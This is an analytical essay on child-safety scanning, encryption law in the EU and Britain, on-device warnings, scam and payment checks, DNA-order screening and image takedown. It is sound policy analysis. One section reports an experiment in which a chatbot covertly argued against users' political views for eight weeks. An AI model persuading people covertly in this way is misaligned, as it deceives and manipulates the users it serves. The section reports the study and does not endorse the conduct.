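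A false alarm can do lasting damage. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but he did not get back the account or the years of email and photographs in it. Matching against a hash list of known images could not have caused this mistake, because the pictures were new.

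### What happened when scanning stopped

The best evidence on what scanning contributes comes from periods when companies did less of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) says that messaging and webmail services came under the EU's rules on confidential communications on 21 December 2020. This left companies without a clear legal basis for scanning private messages. Facebook stopped scanning them in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. NCMEC found that EU-related reports fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks compared with the previous 18. A temporary law restored the legal basis in the summer of 2021.

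The fall was too large and sudden to reflect a change in offenders' behaviour. It shows that Facebook's scanner had been producing a large share of the reports, and that user reports did not make up for its absence. This agrees with Pfefferkorn's survey, in which providers rated scanning the most useful method for CSAM but for no other kind of abuse.

The effect of encrypting Messenger is less clear. Meta began to encrypt Messenger chats by default in December 2023, and total reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, a drop of 43%. But NCMEC had also begun to let companies bundle related incidents, such as many people sharing one viral video, into a single report. Counted as incidents, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, a drop of 19%, so bundling accounts for more than half of the 43% drop. NCMEC attributes part of the remaining drop to Meta's encryption. The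 total covers every company, and several others also reported less that year, so neither percentage measures the effect of encrypting Messenger.

A second legal gap opened in 2026. On 26 March, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary law, which was due to expire on 3 April, according to the Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern that day about the lapse's effect on investigations, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reported. The day after the law expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. A new temporary law followed in late July.

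Because those companies said they would keep scanning, the 2026 gap can't repeat the 2020 experiment. Steady report numbers would only confirm that the scanners were still running. Their decision does suggest that big companies can tolerate some legal uncertainty when stopping would look worse than continuing. A smaller service with fewer lawyers might well have chosen differently.

The number of reports shows how much material was detected, but it is a poor guide to how many children are being abused. In 2021 Facebook examined the child-exploitation content it had reported to NCMEC over two months. More than 90% was the same as, or looked much like, content it had reported before, and copies of six videos made up more than half. There is good reason to remove these copies, because each new one further harms the child in it, but even a very large number of reports about the same few videos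 could lead to very few rescues.

Facebook also studied 150 accounts that it had reported and judged that more than 75% of the account holders had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared a video in outrage, for example. Sharing such a video is still a crime in many countries and harms the child, but arresting these people would not protect anyone from an abuser.

There is much less evidence about rescues. In the early 2020s, Britain's National Crime Agency said that police work on online child abuse led to roughly 800 arrests and the safeguarding of 1,200 children each month. Company reports are an important source of those cases. The figures do not separate cases that began with a scan from those that began with an undercover officer, a seized computer or a child telling a teacher, and nobody knows how many of the children the police would have found without scanning. On this evidence,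 scanning very probably helps to rescue some children, but the number could be large or small. The German civil-liberties group Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the European Commission's own assessment does not clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest of the EU talks from the community site anoni.net.

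The new temporary law requires EU countries to publish how many children they identified as a result of companies' scanning and how many offenders courts convicted. The first figures are due around the summer of 2027 and may be better than the current ones.

All this evidence comes from services that scanned readable messages on their own servers, and most of what they found was already known. It therefore gives little indication of how well a phone would detect newly generated images. NCMEC's AI-related reports for 2025 don't help answer that question either, since most of them came from Amazon's training data.

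### Security

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case against client-side scanning. The group, which included some of the inventors of modern cryptography, argues that scanning creates serious risks for everyone, while the help it can give the police is "at best problematic".

Abelson and colleagues first object that a scanner adds a new way into the phone. It has to read private content before that content is encrypted, so anyone who takes control of the scanner can read it too. They also dispute companies' claim that scanning on the device protects privacy better than scanning on a server, because a server can scan only what people choose to upload, whereas a phone also holds their notes, drafts and photographs they never meant to send. Putting the scanner on every phone also lets attackers reverse-engineer it in their own time, as the programmers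 who extracted NeuralHash showed.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency, GCHQ, made the opposing case in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They divided online child abuse into situations such as grooming by a stranger, offenders trading images and teenagers sharing pictures of themselves, and argued that each needs its own tools. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations. They repeatedly argued that "*details matter*" and that sweeping claims about encryption lead to bad decisions.

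Levy and Robinson are right that designs differ enormously. A scanner that can look only at pictures being sent from one app is much less dangerous than one that can search the whole phone. Apple's design would have done nothing on a phone with iCloud Photos switched off. Phones already contain software that reads private content, such as keyboards that suggest the next word, but a keyboard is not supposed to report its owner to anyone, while a scanner that reports needs a channel for doing so. Levy and Robinson also say that their paper is "not a full security analysis" of any particular system. It shows that a safe design might exist, but Apple, which has more money and control over its phones than almost any other company, tried to build one and gave up.

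### Expansion to other content

A person cannot tell from a hash what picture it was made from. If a government added a protest leaflet or a cartoon of its president to the list, a phone's owner could not tell that entry from the others. Abelson and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw, because a system that can search every phone for one kind of picture can search for any kind. They describe such scanning as bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

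Apple's design included several safeguards against this. A single government could not add a hash, because the same hash had to come from a second country. Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that users could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's, and outside auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing. If a leaflet's hash still ended up on the list, a reviewer would see that the matching image wasn't CSAM. Levy and Robinson likewise favour lists that several child-protection groups in different countries have approved.

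These protections are good against secret tampering but weak against an open change in the law. A parliament can order a company to scan for terrorist videos as well, to lower the threshold, or to use a list from one national authority. A company that has already built the scanner can no longer say that it lacks the means to comply. Apple later came to much the same view.

A classifier makes the problem worse because there is no list to audit. Its makers can retrain it to look for a different subject, and even an expert who examined the new weights would struggle to work out what it flags.

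The EU negotiations show how the scope of scanning can grow. At least nine governments want companies to be able to search unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises. Companies can only find grooming by analysing conversations. These searches are all meant to protect children, so they aren't evidence that governments would go on to search for political content. But extending the search from known images to new ones also raises the number of false alarms from a handful to a million.

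### Error and evasion

The IWF wrote in November 2025 that the technology for matching known images is effective, privacy-preserving and already in use. The measured rates support this on accuracy, but they don't support extending the claim to classifiers. People on both sides often argue as if the two were one technology. Opponents quote classifier error rates against proposals that involve only matching, and supporters quote PhotoDNA's accuracy in favour of laws that would also allow searches for new material.

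Even a perfect match can lead to the wrong person. Someone can send an illegal image to a person they want to harm, and a scanner that checks incoming messages will then flag the victim. Scanning only outgoing images avoids most of this problem. Franking, which can prove who sent a message, would help a victim show what happened.

Determined offenders can also avoid the scanner by moving to an app that doesn't scan, using an altered version of one that does, or changing a file until it no longer matches. Supporters fairly point out that many offenders don't bother. Facebook's scanning was public knowledge, yet people sent known abuse videos over its services millions of times. A scanner on the phone would probably catch many of the same careless people. It would catch few members of organised groups, who have the most reason to take precautions and whose private chats are the main argument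 for scanning encrypted messages.

Some of these problems shrink if the phone refuses to send a listed file and tells nobody. A false match then blocks one innocent picture, and fewer copies of old abuse images would circulate, which would help the victims. The police would gain no leads, and a government that controlled the list could still use it for censorship, though not to find out who had tried to send what. For known CSAM, this seems the most defensible form of client-side scanning.

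It would still do nothing about a new fake nude in a class group chat. A reporting classifier might flag the picture, but only by exposing a vast number of innocent families to inspection. The case for scanning encrypted messages is therefore weaker for AI-generated images than for the old photographs and videos that have dominated the debate.

### The law in the European Union

The new temporary law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028. It lets messaging and email companies scan private messages for CSAM and grooming, despite the EU's confidentiality rules. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that do so.

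The law does not apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Members of Parliament voted for this wording on 9 July, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The words "will be" cover a picture that is waiting on the phone for the app to encrypt it, so a company can't rely on this law to scan the picture before encryption.

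For unencrypted messages, the Parliament and Council require a person to confirm a suspected new image, or suspected grooming, before the company reports it. They don't require this when an image's hash matches that of a known image. Companies also have to publish the number and share of false alarms for each technology they use. If they comply fully, outsiders will finally be able to compare how scanners perform on real messages.

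The European Commission's first draft of a permanent law, in May 2022, included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. Parliament rejected the scanning, and the national governments did too after years of argument, as Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law.

They still disagreed about everything else that could be scanned. Most governments and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning of all users permanent. Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, only for known material and only with a judge's approval. A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

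The protection for encrypted messages was then in doubt again. On 1 December the French news service Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side. Reuter reports that it would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan on the device. Signal could refuse because the scanning would be voluntary, but users of a service that chose to scan would lose a protection they have today.

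Both sides stepped up their campaigns that week. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless it secured an agreement "without delay". Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent opponent of the law, publicised the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

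As of 5 December 2026 there was no deal, and the next talks were due on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law and its exclusion of encrypted messages stay in force until April 2028. If they succeed, a messaging company should check whether the final text keeps that exclusion, and whether the exclusion still covers messages that an app is about to encrypt.

### The law in Britain, and the human rights court

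In Britain, section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 could apply to encrypted messages. It lets Ofcom order a service by notice to use approved technology to find CSAM in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom can also order the service to make its best efforts to develop such technology. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must get a report from an independent expert and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate.

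The technology must also meet government-approved minimum accuracy standards. In December 2024 Ofcom proposed to judge tools by auditing the developer's evidence, possibly with independent performance tests as well. An audit alone would be a mistake for classifiers, because a developer's figure, like Thorn's 99.9%, can be true and still mislead people about what will happen on a real service. The standard should therefore include a maximum false-alarm rate on ordinary private pictures.

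When Parliament was passing the Act, WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. Ministers replied in September 2023 that Ofcom would order scanning only where it was technically feasible, but they kept the power to order it. In November 2026, Ofcom said that it can't regulate users' devices, which makes an order to scan on phones unlikely for now. This may not settle the question, because a messaging app is part of a service that Ofcom does regulate, even though it runs on a user's phone.

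Any such order would also have to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian order that Telegram help the security service decrypt the messages of several terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. The court agreed that the duty to decrypt would affect all users, including people not under suspicion, and found it disproportionate.

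The ruling doesn't directly decide whether client-side scanning is lawful. Russia wanted the means to decrypt messages, whereas a scanner reads messages before they are encrypted and leaves the encryption intact. A government could argue that this difference matters. But the court's main concern was that a measure aimed at a few suspects would expose everyone else, and a scanner on every phone does that by design.

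Governments can point to an older case, *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), in which somebody had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy, and that other users' confidentiality could not always come first. Because the case concerned one known offence and one unknown suspect, it supports laws that help the police follow up a particular report. It gives much less support to searching the messages of people who haven't been accused of anything.

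## Protecting and helping the people who receive the content

A phone can also check pictures for its owner's benefit without telling anyone else. Content has to become readable before a person can view or act on it, so a safeguard at that point works whether the sender used a hosted model or a local one, and whether the message came over Instagram or Signal. Other checks by recipients also work in all these cases, such as a son calling his mother back before sending her money, a bank holding a transfer, or a laboratory supplier checking an order.

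Many of these measures depend on potential victims to protect themselves, although they did nothing to create the danger. A girl has to decide whether to open a blurred picture, and a widower has to doubt a voice he knows. People who are frightened, lonely or young will sometimes make the wrong decision. Banks and suppliers can take over part of the work because they can pay staff to watch for deception full-time.

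### Nudity warnings

When a picture reaches a child's iPhone through Messages, a classifier on the phone estimates whether it shows nudity. If it probably does, the phone blurs it and offers advice and ways to block the sender or message a trusted adult. The phone gives a similar warning before the child sends a nude picture. Teenagers can dismiss these warnings, but if parents have set a passcode, a child under 13 can't view a blurred picture until they enter it.

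Apple says that when a phone detects and blurs a nude picture, the company doesn't receive the picture or learn of the detection. A child who gets a nude over iMessage or FaceTime can choose to report the sender. Apple receives the picture only if the child does so, and may then pass it to the police. Client-side scanning with automatic reporting takes this choice away from the phone's owner. A mistaken blur is also only a nuisance, since no stranger sees the picture.

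Apple's feature, Communication Safety, is on by default for users under 18, and Apple (2026) announced that it would also block gore and violence. Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* describes a similar feature for teenagers and supervised children that works only on still images in the Google Messages app. Meta blurs nude images in teenagers' Instagram messages. It designed the check to run on the phone so that it would also work in encrypted chats, according to Thurrott's *Instagram to Automatically Blur Nudes Received by Teens in DMs*.

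These classifiers can all work without distinguishing photographs from fakes. But a blur mainly protects the person holding the phone. It spares a girl from a stranger's unwanted nude and gives her a moment to reconsider before she sends one of herself. It does little for a girl whose face is in a fake nude, because the boys in the group chat want to see it and can tap through the warning.

The published results come mostly from Meta. Mediaweek reported that users left unopened more than 40% of the blurred images they received in June 2025, and that 45% of people who saw a warning about forwarding one in May decided not to. Some of them would have made the same choice without the blur or the warning, and Meta gave no comparison group. A better test would be to repeat Meta's 2021 survey, which was run before the blur existed. In that survey, 19% of young teenagers on Instagram reported seeing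 unwanted nude images, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, dismissed such surveys as "notoriously problematic", but a fall between two identical surveys would still be stronger evidence than a count of unopened images.

There is also reason to want outside checks. TIME reported on researchers who tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputes the findings.

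### Scam warnings during calls and messages

Google's Scam Detection uses a model on the phone to check calls for patterns typical of scams, such as a caller who claims to be from the bank and presses for an urgent transfer. If it detects a likely scam, the phone warns its owner during the call. A similar feature checks conversations in Google Messages. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* says that the phone processes call audio only momentarily and doesn't record it or send it to anyone.

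The warning responds to what the caller asks for, so it doesn't matter how convincing a cloned voice is. But the feature has two large gaps. It covers calls made through Google's phone app, so it misses scam calls over WhatsApp, and call detection is off by default. Google has a fair privacy reason for this default, since a call is more fleeting than a stored message, but the people most at risk may be the least likely to find the setting. Google's *Use Scam Detection* also warns that the feature can't catch every scam.

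Google's evidence provides little information about losses. Google (2025) reports that Android's defences protect users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but this figure covers all its filters, not just these warnings. PhoneArena's *Android vs. iOS* describes a survey of 5,000 people by Google and the polling company YouGov, in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the past week. But the two groups differ in other ways, and people who receive fewer scam texts don't necessarily lose less money. Google could find out much more by switching call warnings on for a random half of new phones and comparing how many owners in each half later report a fraud to their bank.

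### Britain's plan for children's phones

The British government wants phones to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude pictures. On 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to act. The government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* said that the block should apply to new and existing phones and tablets, and that only adults who proved their age should be able to switch it off. If the companies failed, ministers would legislate, with fines and perhaps criminal liability for executives.

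Technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the block should cover the camera, messaging apps, search and file sharing, as Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026) records. Earlier in the year, Apple had introduced age checks for British iPhone users and turned on its safety features for anyone it had not verified as an adult. But those features didn't cover the camera, search or most other companies' apps, and they blurred pictures that the government wanted blocked.

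On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments". *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* credits both with changes to their operating systems that would make it harder for children to share nudes, and with progress from blurring nude images to blocking them. She did not say which company had promised what. Apple said it had shared plans to strengthen Communication Safety, while Google said it was "pleased to have made progress", according to The Star's *UK to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how far the offers fell short.

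Nandy decided that they fell so far short that a law was needed. Under the principles in the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, phones must block nude images in every feature and app for anyone under 18. The block must be on by default, and only users verified as adults may bypass it. The government also wants any app used by children to prevent them from seeing or sharing nudity. Nandy gave no date for a bill, did not specify which devices it would cover, and promised to reconsider if the companies acted first.

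The strongest argument for the plan concerns children who are tricked or pressured into undressing for a camera. In 2025, NCMEC received an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion, in which an offender obtains a sexual picture and then demands money. It knows of at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after this happened to them. A warning can fail if a skilled manipulator tells the child to ignore it. A camera that blocks the picture prevents the abuse image from existing, which no messaging service can do.

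Ministers have sometimes overstated the numbers. Nandy told MPs that children had made 91% of "these images", a passage that Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) marks as corrected. The 91% was the share of the IWF's 2024 reports that contained at least one such image, and one report can cover many images. For 2025, IWF's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) puts the share at 85% of reports, but only 25% of individual images and 45% of videos. Those images and videos still totalled more than 140,000 files.

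Blocking would also do more than blurring to counter fake nudes. If it worked in every app, a boy's phone would not display the picture that an undressing app had just made, and neither would his classmates' phones. But the picture might still exist on the app's server, and the boy could use a laptop, which the plan for phones and tablets doesn't cover.

### Objections on age, accuracy and expansion

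The block depends on knowing who is an adult. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, objected in March to Apple's age checks, which it said left 35 million people with "a child's device" unless they handed over personal information. Malwarebytes' *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) reports that the group also points out that children can use phones registered to adults. This could be common. Peter Fortune, a Conservative spokesman, told MPs that 90% of 12-year-olds have hand-me-down phones. If a parent passes on a phone without resetting it, the phone may keep treating the child as a verified adult.

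The government says companies must protect children without "collecting any data". Companies can do that for the pictures, which never need to leave the phone, but it is much harder for the age check, because somebody has to look at a document, a payment card or a face at least once. The law could require the checker to keep only the answer, "over 18", and delete the rest.

Accuracy also matters more once users can't dismiss a mistake. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on two collections of artworks. The researchers counted all the artworks as safe, but the classifiers wrongly flagged between 7% and 48% of them. The most accurate classifier did better only because it let more nudity through in general. Art is unusually hard to classify, and these were not Apple's or Google's classifiers, so phones should do much better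 on everyday photographs.

Even a good classifier would block some innocent pictures. If a teenager took 20 pictures a day and the phone blocked one innocent picture in a thousand (both figures are invented), it would block about seven a year. Most would be holiday snaps that nobody misses, but one might be a photograph of a rash that a doctor had asked for. The companies raised both examples with ministers, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images for children*. A 17-year-old should have some way to get medical help that doesn't depend on a classifier's decision.

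The government's main evidence that blocking works is HarmBlock, a product that the British company SafeToNet sells. The company's chairman calls it tamperproof and says no data leaves the application. HarmBlock's source code isn't public, and neither the company's statements nor the government's announcements give a measured error rate or compare how many children came to harm with and without it.

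The fiercest objection is that the system will expand to detect more than nudity. *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026), a statement that Malwarebytes attributes to Signal, predicts that phones will detect "nudity today and political speech tomorrow" and that governments will use such tools to report people automatically. When a member of the House of Lords raised the same worry, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the demand concerned only nudity detection and that verified adults could switch it off, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026).

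That answer describes the current plan, but there is already pressure to widen it. In recommendations published by the IWF (2026), child-protection groups suggest considering mandatory CSAM detection and blocking on *all* devices, including adults'. This is far from political censorship, but it would remove adults' right to switch the check off, which the minister had offered as reassurance.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, calls scanning on the device "the least evil approach" but warns that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. Parliament could pass a ban on reporting, but a later Parliament could repeal it. On balance, the case is strong for a default warning that teenagers can dismiss and for a firm block on younger children's cameras, but weaker for an absolute block on everyone under 18, at least until someone independent has measured the errors.

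### How well people spot AI content

Adults whose phones don't check content for them have to rely on their own judgement, which is poor. In 2024 the psychologist Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers, with more than 86,000 participants, on how well people tell AI-made content from real content. Guessing would be right half the time in most of these tests.

| Content | Average accuracy | 95% range |
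|---|---|---|
| Voices and other audio | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% |

Every range includes 50%, so the pooled results can't rule out that people were guessing. Training, feedback and help from software raised average accuracy to about 65%. The papers tested generators that are now old, and the output of newer ones is probably harder to spot.

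Later studies of a single medium gave similar results. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings and asked whether both came from the same speaker. People accepted an AI clone as the real person about 80% of the time. When they heard one voice and were asked whether it was real, they recognised AI voices only about 60% of the time. In a Microsoft quiz that drew about 287,000 answers from 12,500 people, players correctly told real images from AI-made ones 62% of the time.

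A person who is right 60% of the time also doubts a lot of genuine content. If one voice message in a hundred is a clone, a listener who misses 40% of clones and doubts 40% of real messages will wrongly suspect about 40 real messages for every clone they receive. Advice to listen for odd breathing or count the fingers in a picture is therefore close to useless as a defence against fraud. Teaching people to check a surprising request through another channel makes more sense.

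### Lessons, warnings and fact-checks

Teaching people to judge claims works better than teaching them to spot fakes, though the gains are modest and often fade. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave people in the United States and India a short list of tips for recognising false news. Sumitra Badrinathan sent trainers to homes in Bihar, a poor Indian state, to give a one-hour lesson before the 2019 election, and later worked with Priyadarshi Amar and others on a full course in Bihar's classrooms. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues bought YouTube advertisements that warned viewers about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating, before they encountered them.

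| Treatment | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, national US sample | Gap between belief in true and false headlines grew by 26.5% | Still measurable several weeks later |
| Tips, educated Indians online | The same gap grew by 17.5% | No longer measurable several weeks later |
| Tips, largely rural area of northern India | No measurable effect | – |
| One-hour lesson at home, Bihar | No clear effect overall | – |
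| Four classroom lessons over 14 weeks, Bihar | Pupils judged true and false health claims better | At least four months |
| Warning advertisement on YouTube | About 5 percentage points more viewers recognised the technique | Tested within a day |

The classroom course is the most encouraging of these, partly because the pupils' parents also became better at judging claims. But it took months of teaching, which a messaging service can't provide through a pop-up. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the benefit of warning texts and videos can last about a month, and that a reminder extends it.

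A vague warning can backfire. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning didn't help them find the fakes, but it made them more likely to dismiss real videos as fake. A useful warning describes a particular trick ("nobody from your bank will ask you to move money to a safe account") and what to do about it. In American experiments by Jeremy Burke and colleagues, a few minutes of education about investment fraud made people less susceptible to fraudulent offers, and the effect lasted for months if they got a reminder. The experiments used made-up offers, so they didn't measure whether people lost less money to real fraud.

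Fact-checks can be sent through the same encrypted channels as rumours. In Zimbabwe in 2020, Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu had a trusted local organisation send its WhatsApp subscribers short messages correcting false claims about Covid-19. Knowledge rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The share of people who reported potentially harmful behaviour, such as ignoring the lockdown, fell by 30 percentage points. That drop is remarkably large for a text message, and people may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

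Bowles and Larreguy later helped run a longer trial in South Africa, where participants received fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Participants became better at recognising false claims that no fact-check had covered, and short texts worked better than podcasts. However, the researchers paid participants for their attention, which an ordinary service would have to attract without payment.

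### Tiplines

Fact-checkers can't see what circulates in private groups, so they need members to send them examples. A tipline is an account on a messaging service to which anyone can forward a suspect message. Software compares the message with claims that fact-checkers have already examined, using hashes for pictures and similarity of meaning for text. If it finds a match, it sends back the existing fact-check within seconds. Otherwise, it queues the message for a person to review.

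Tiplines leave encryption intact because a participant chooses to share the message, as with a report to the service. They also let fact-checkers see what is spreading. Ashkan Kazemi and colleagues compared messages sent to a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 election with those in public groups. About 67% of the images shared more than 100 times in the groups had also reached the tipline, but only 23% of the texts shared that often had.

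Since 2024, a coalition of Indian fact-checkers has run a tipline for audio and video that people suspect is AI-made. The coalition can consult forensic experts and use detection software that ordinary recipients don't have. The analysis can take hours or days, which is acceptable for a political rumour but far too slow for someone on the phone with a scammer. A tipline also helps only people who already have doubts. There is good evidence that tiplines find viral content, but much less on whether using them leads people to believe fewer false things.

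When someone forwards a message to a tipline, the fact-checker also learns something about that person. The tipline should store phone numbers separately from the messages and delete them soon, especially when the rumour concerns the government.

### Influence that nobody notices

Chatbots could also influence people without sending anything that looks like propaganda. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

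This is a reason to spend less of a limited budget on countering hidden influence than on countering open persuasion, and it weakens any case for monitoring private conversations to find hidden influence. A chatbot that persuades covertly has to wait for an opening, and a remark or two in a conversation about something else makes a weak argument. However, the result concerns one policy on which people already had a view. A chatbot might have more influence on a subject that is new to them, such as an unknown candidate in a local election, or over several years.

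A popular chatbot that nudged a whole electorate in the same direction could also decide a close election by shifting the vote one point. Outside testers could look for evidence of this in the chatbot's behaviour by posing as thousands of imaginary users and asking the same questions, without reading anyone's real conversations. Scams differ because a swindler needs to persuade only one person, once, and usually does so openly.

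### Checks before money moves

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. No one else on the call was real. A few months later, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded exactly like the chief executive and wanted help with a secret deal. The caller hung up when the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days before.

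A call-back rule makes the executive's caution routine. Whoever receives an unexpected request for money ends the conversation and calls the person back on a number they already had, not one from the message. Families can agree on a secret question for the same purpose. The rule doesn't reduce anyone's privacy or depend on spotting a fake. The evidence for it is mainly cases like these, because nobody seems to have run a large trial. It also fails when the victim trusts the swindler completely. In a romance scam, a widow who called her "engineer" back on the number she already had would reach the swindler.

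Banks can help protect people from scams by checking the payee's name. Before a transfer, the customer types the name, and the payee's bank says whether it matches the account. British banks introduced this check in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. It works well against a forged invoice that pairs a real builder's name with a thief's account number. SurePay, a Dutch company that sells the check, has claimed an 81% fall in fraud in the Netherlands, but it has an interest in reporting a large fall, and some thieves may have switched to tricks the check doesn't catch. A scammer can give the real name of an accomplice who holds the account, or tell the victim to expect a mismatch and ignore it.

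A delay gives the victim time to calm down and somebody else time to ask questions. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Google has tried a 30-second pause in Britain. If someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller, the phone displays a warning and makes them wait before continuing.

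A pause helps more if the person who uses it knows what to ask. Researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated a training course for bank staff offered by AARP, an American organisation for older people, and found that trained staff saved 16 times as much of their customers' money as untrained staff. A few large transfers can greatly change such a ratio, but it is plausible that training helps, since a clerk who has heard the "safe account" story before can recognise it when a frightened customer can't.

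British losses to scams in which the victim authorises the payment fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance. Payee checks spread during those years, but banks also changed their warnings and monitoring, so nobody can say how much of the 23% fall came from any one measure. The new power to delay payments came too late to explain much of the fall.

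These checks add little surveillance, because a bank already has a record of every payment. They do delay some honest customers' payments, such as a house deposit or a funeral bill. Banks can limit this by holding only unusually large payments to new recipients. Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 for each claim. This reduces victims' losses and gives banks a financial reason to question customers about suspicious payments.

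### Checks before DNA leaves the supplier

Someone who uses a local model to help make a biological weapon still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous viruses and toxins. If they find a match, they can ask the customer to show that they have a legitimate reason for the order and a suitable laboratory.

Two studies show how such screening can fail and how suppliers can improve it. In a 2024 study, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences no longer closely resembled the originals, without making any of the proteins. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After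 their makers updated them, the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to keep working.

Screening can keep up with AI, but only at DNA suppliers that use it, keep it current and act on the results. It has been largely voluntary, and a careful attacker would look for the supplier with the weakest screening. Laboratory machines that print DNA on the spot create another gap unless they screen each sequence. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders and every machine maker to build in screening would do more than further improvements at companies that already screen well.

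Screening DNA orders can reveal a company's unpublished research to whoever runs the database. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts the requested sequence before comparing it with the list of hazardous sequences, so it can find a match without learning what else the customer ordered. This resembles Apple's abandoned photo-matching design more than it resembles reading messages, but DNA suppliers' customers are mostly laboratories, and the check covers only the DNA they order.

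### Getting pictures taken down

When classmates have already shared a fake nude of a girl, the priority is to stop more people from seeing it. NCMEC's Take It Down service is for anyone who was under 18 in a sexual picture. The victim selects the file on their phone or computer, which calculates its hash. NCMEC receives only the hash and passes it to participating companies, which look for matching files on their services and can delete them. Adults can use a similar service, StopNCII.org.

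In 2025 people asked Take It Down for help with more than 273,000 images and videos, in over 130,000 submissions, according to NCMEC. These figures show a great need for the service, but they don't measure how many copies companies found or removed. Companies take part voluntarily. NCMEC separately sends removal notices to sites where it knows of an abuse image, and in 2025 the files came down after an average of 2.6 days. That delay matters more when an image is spreading through a school than when it is on a page few people visit.

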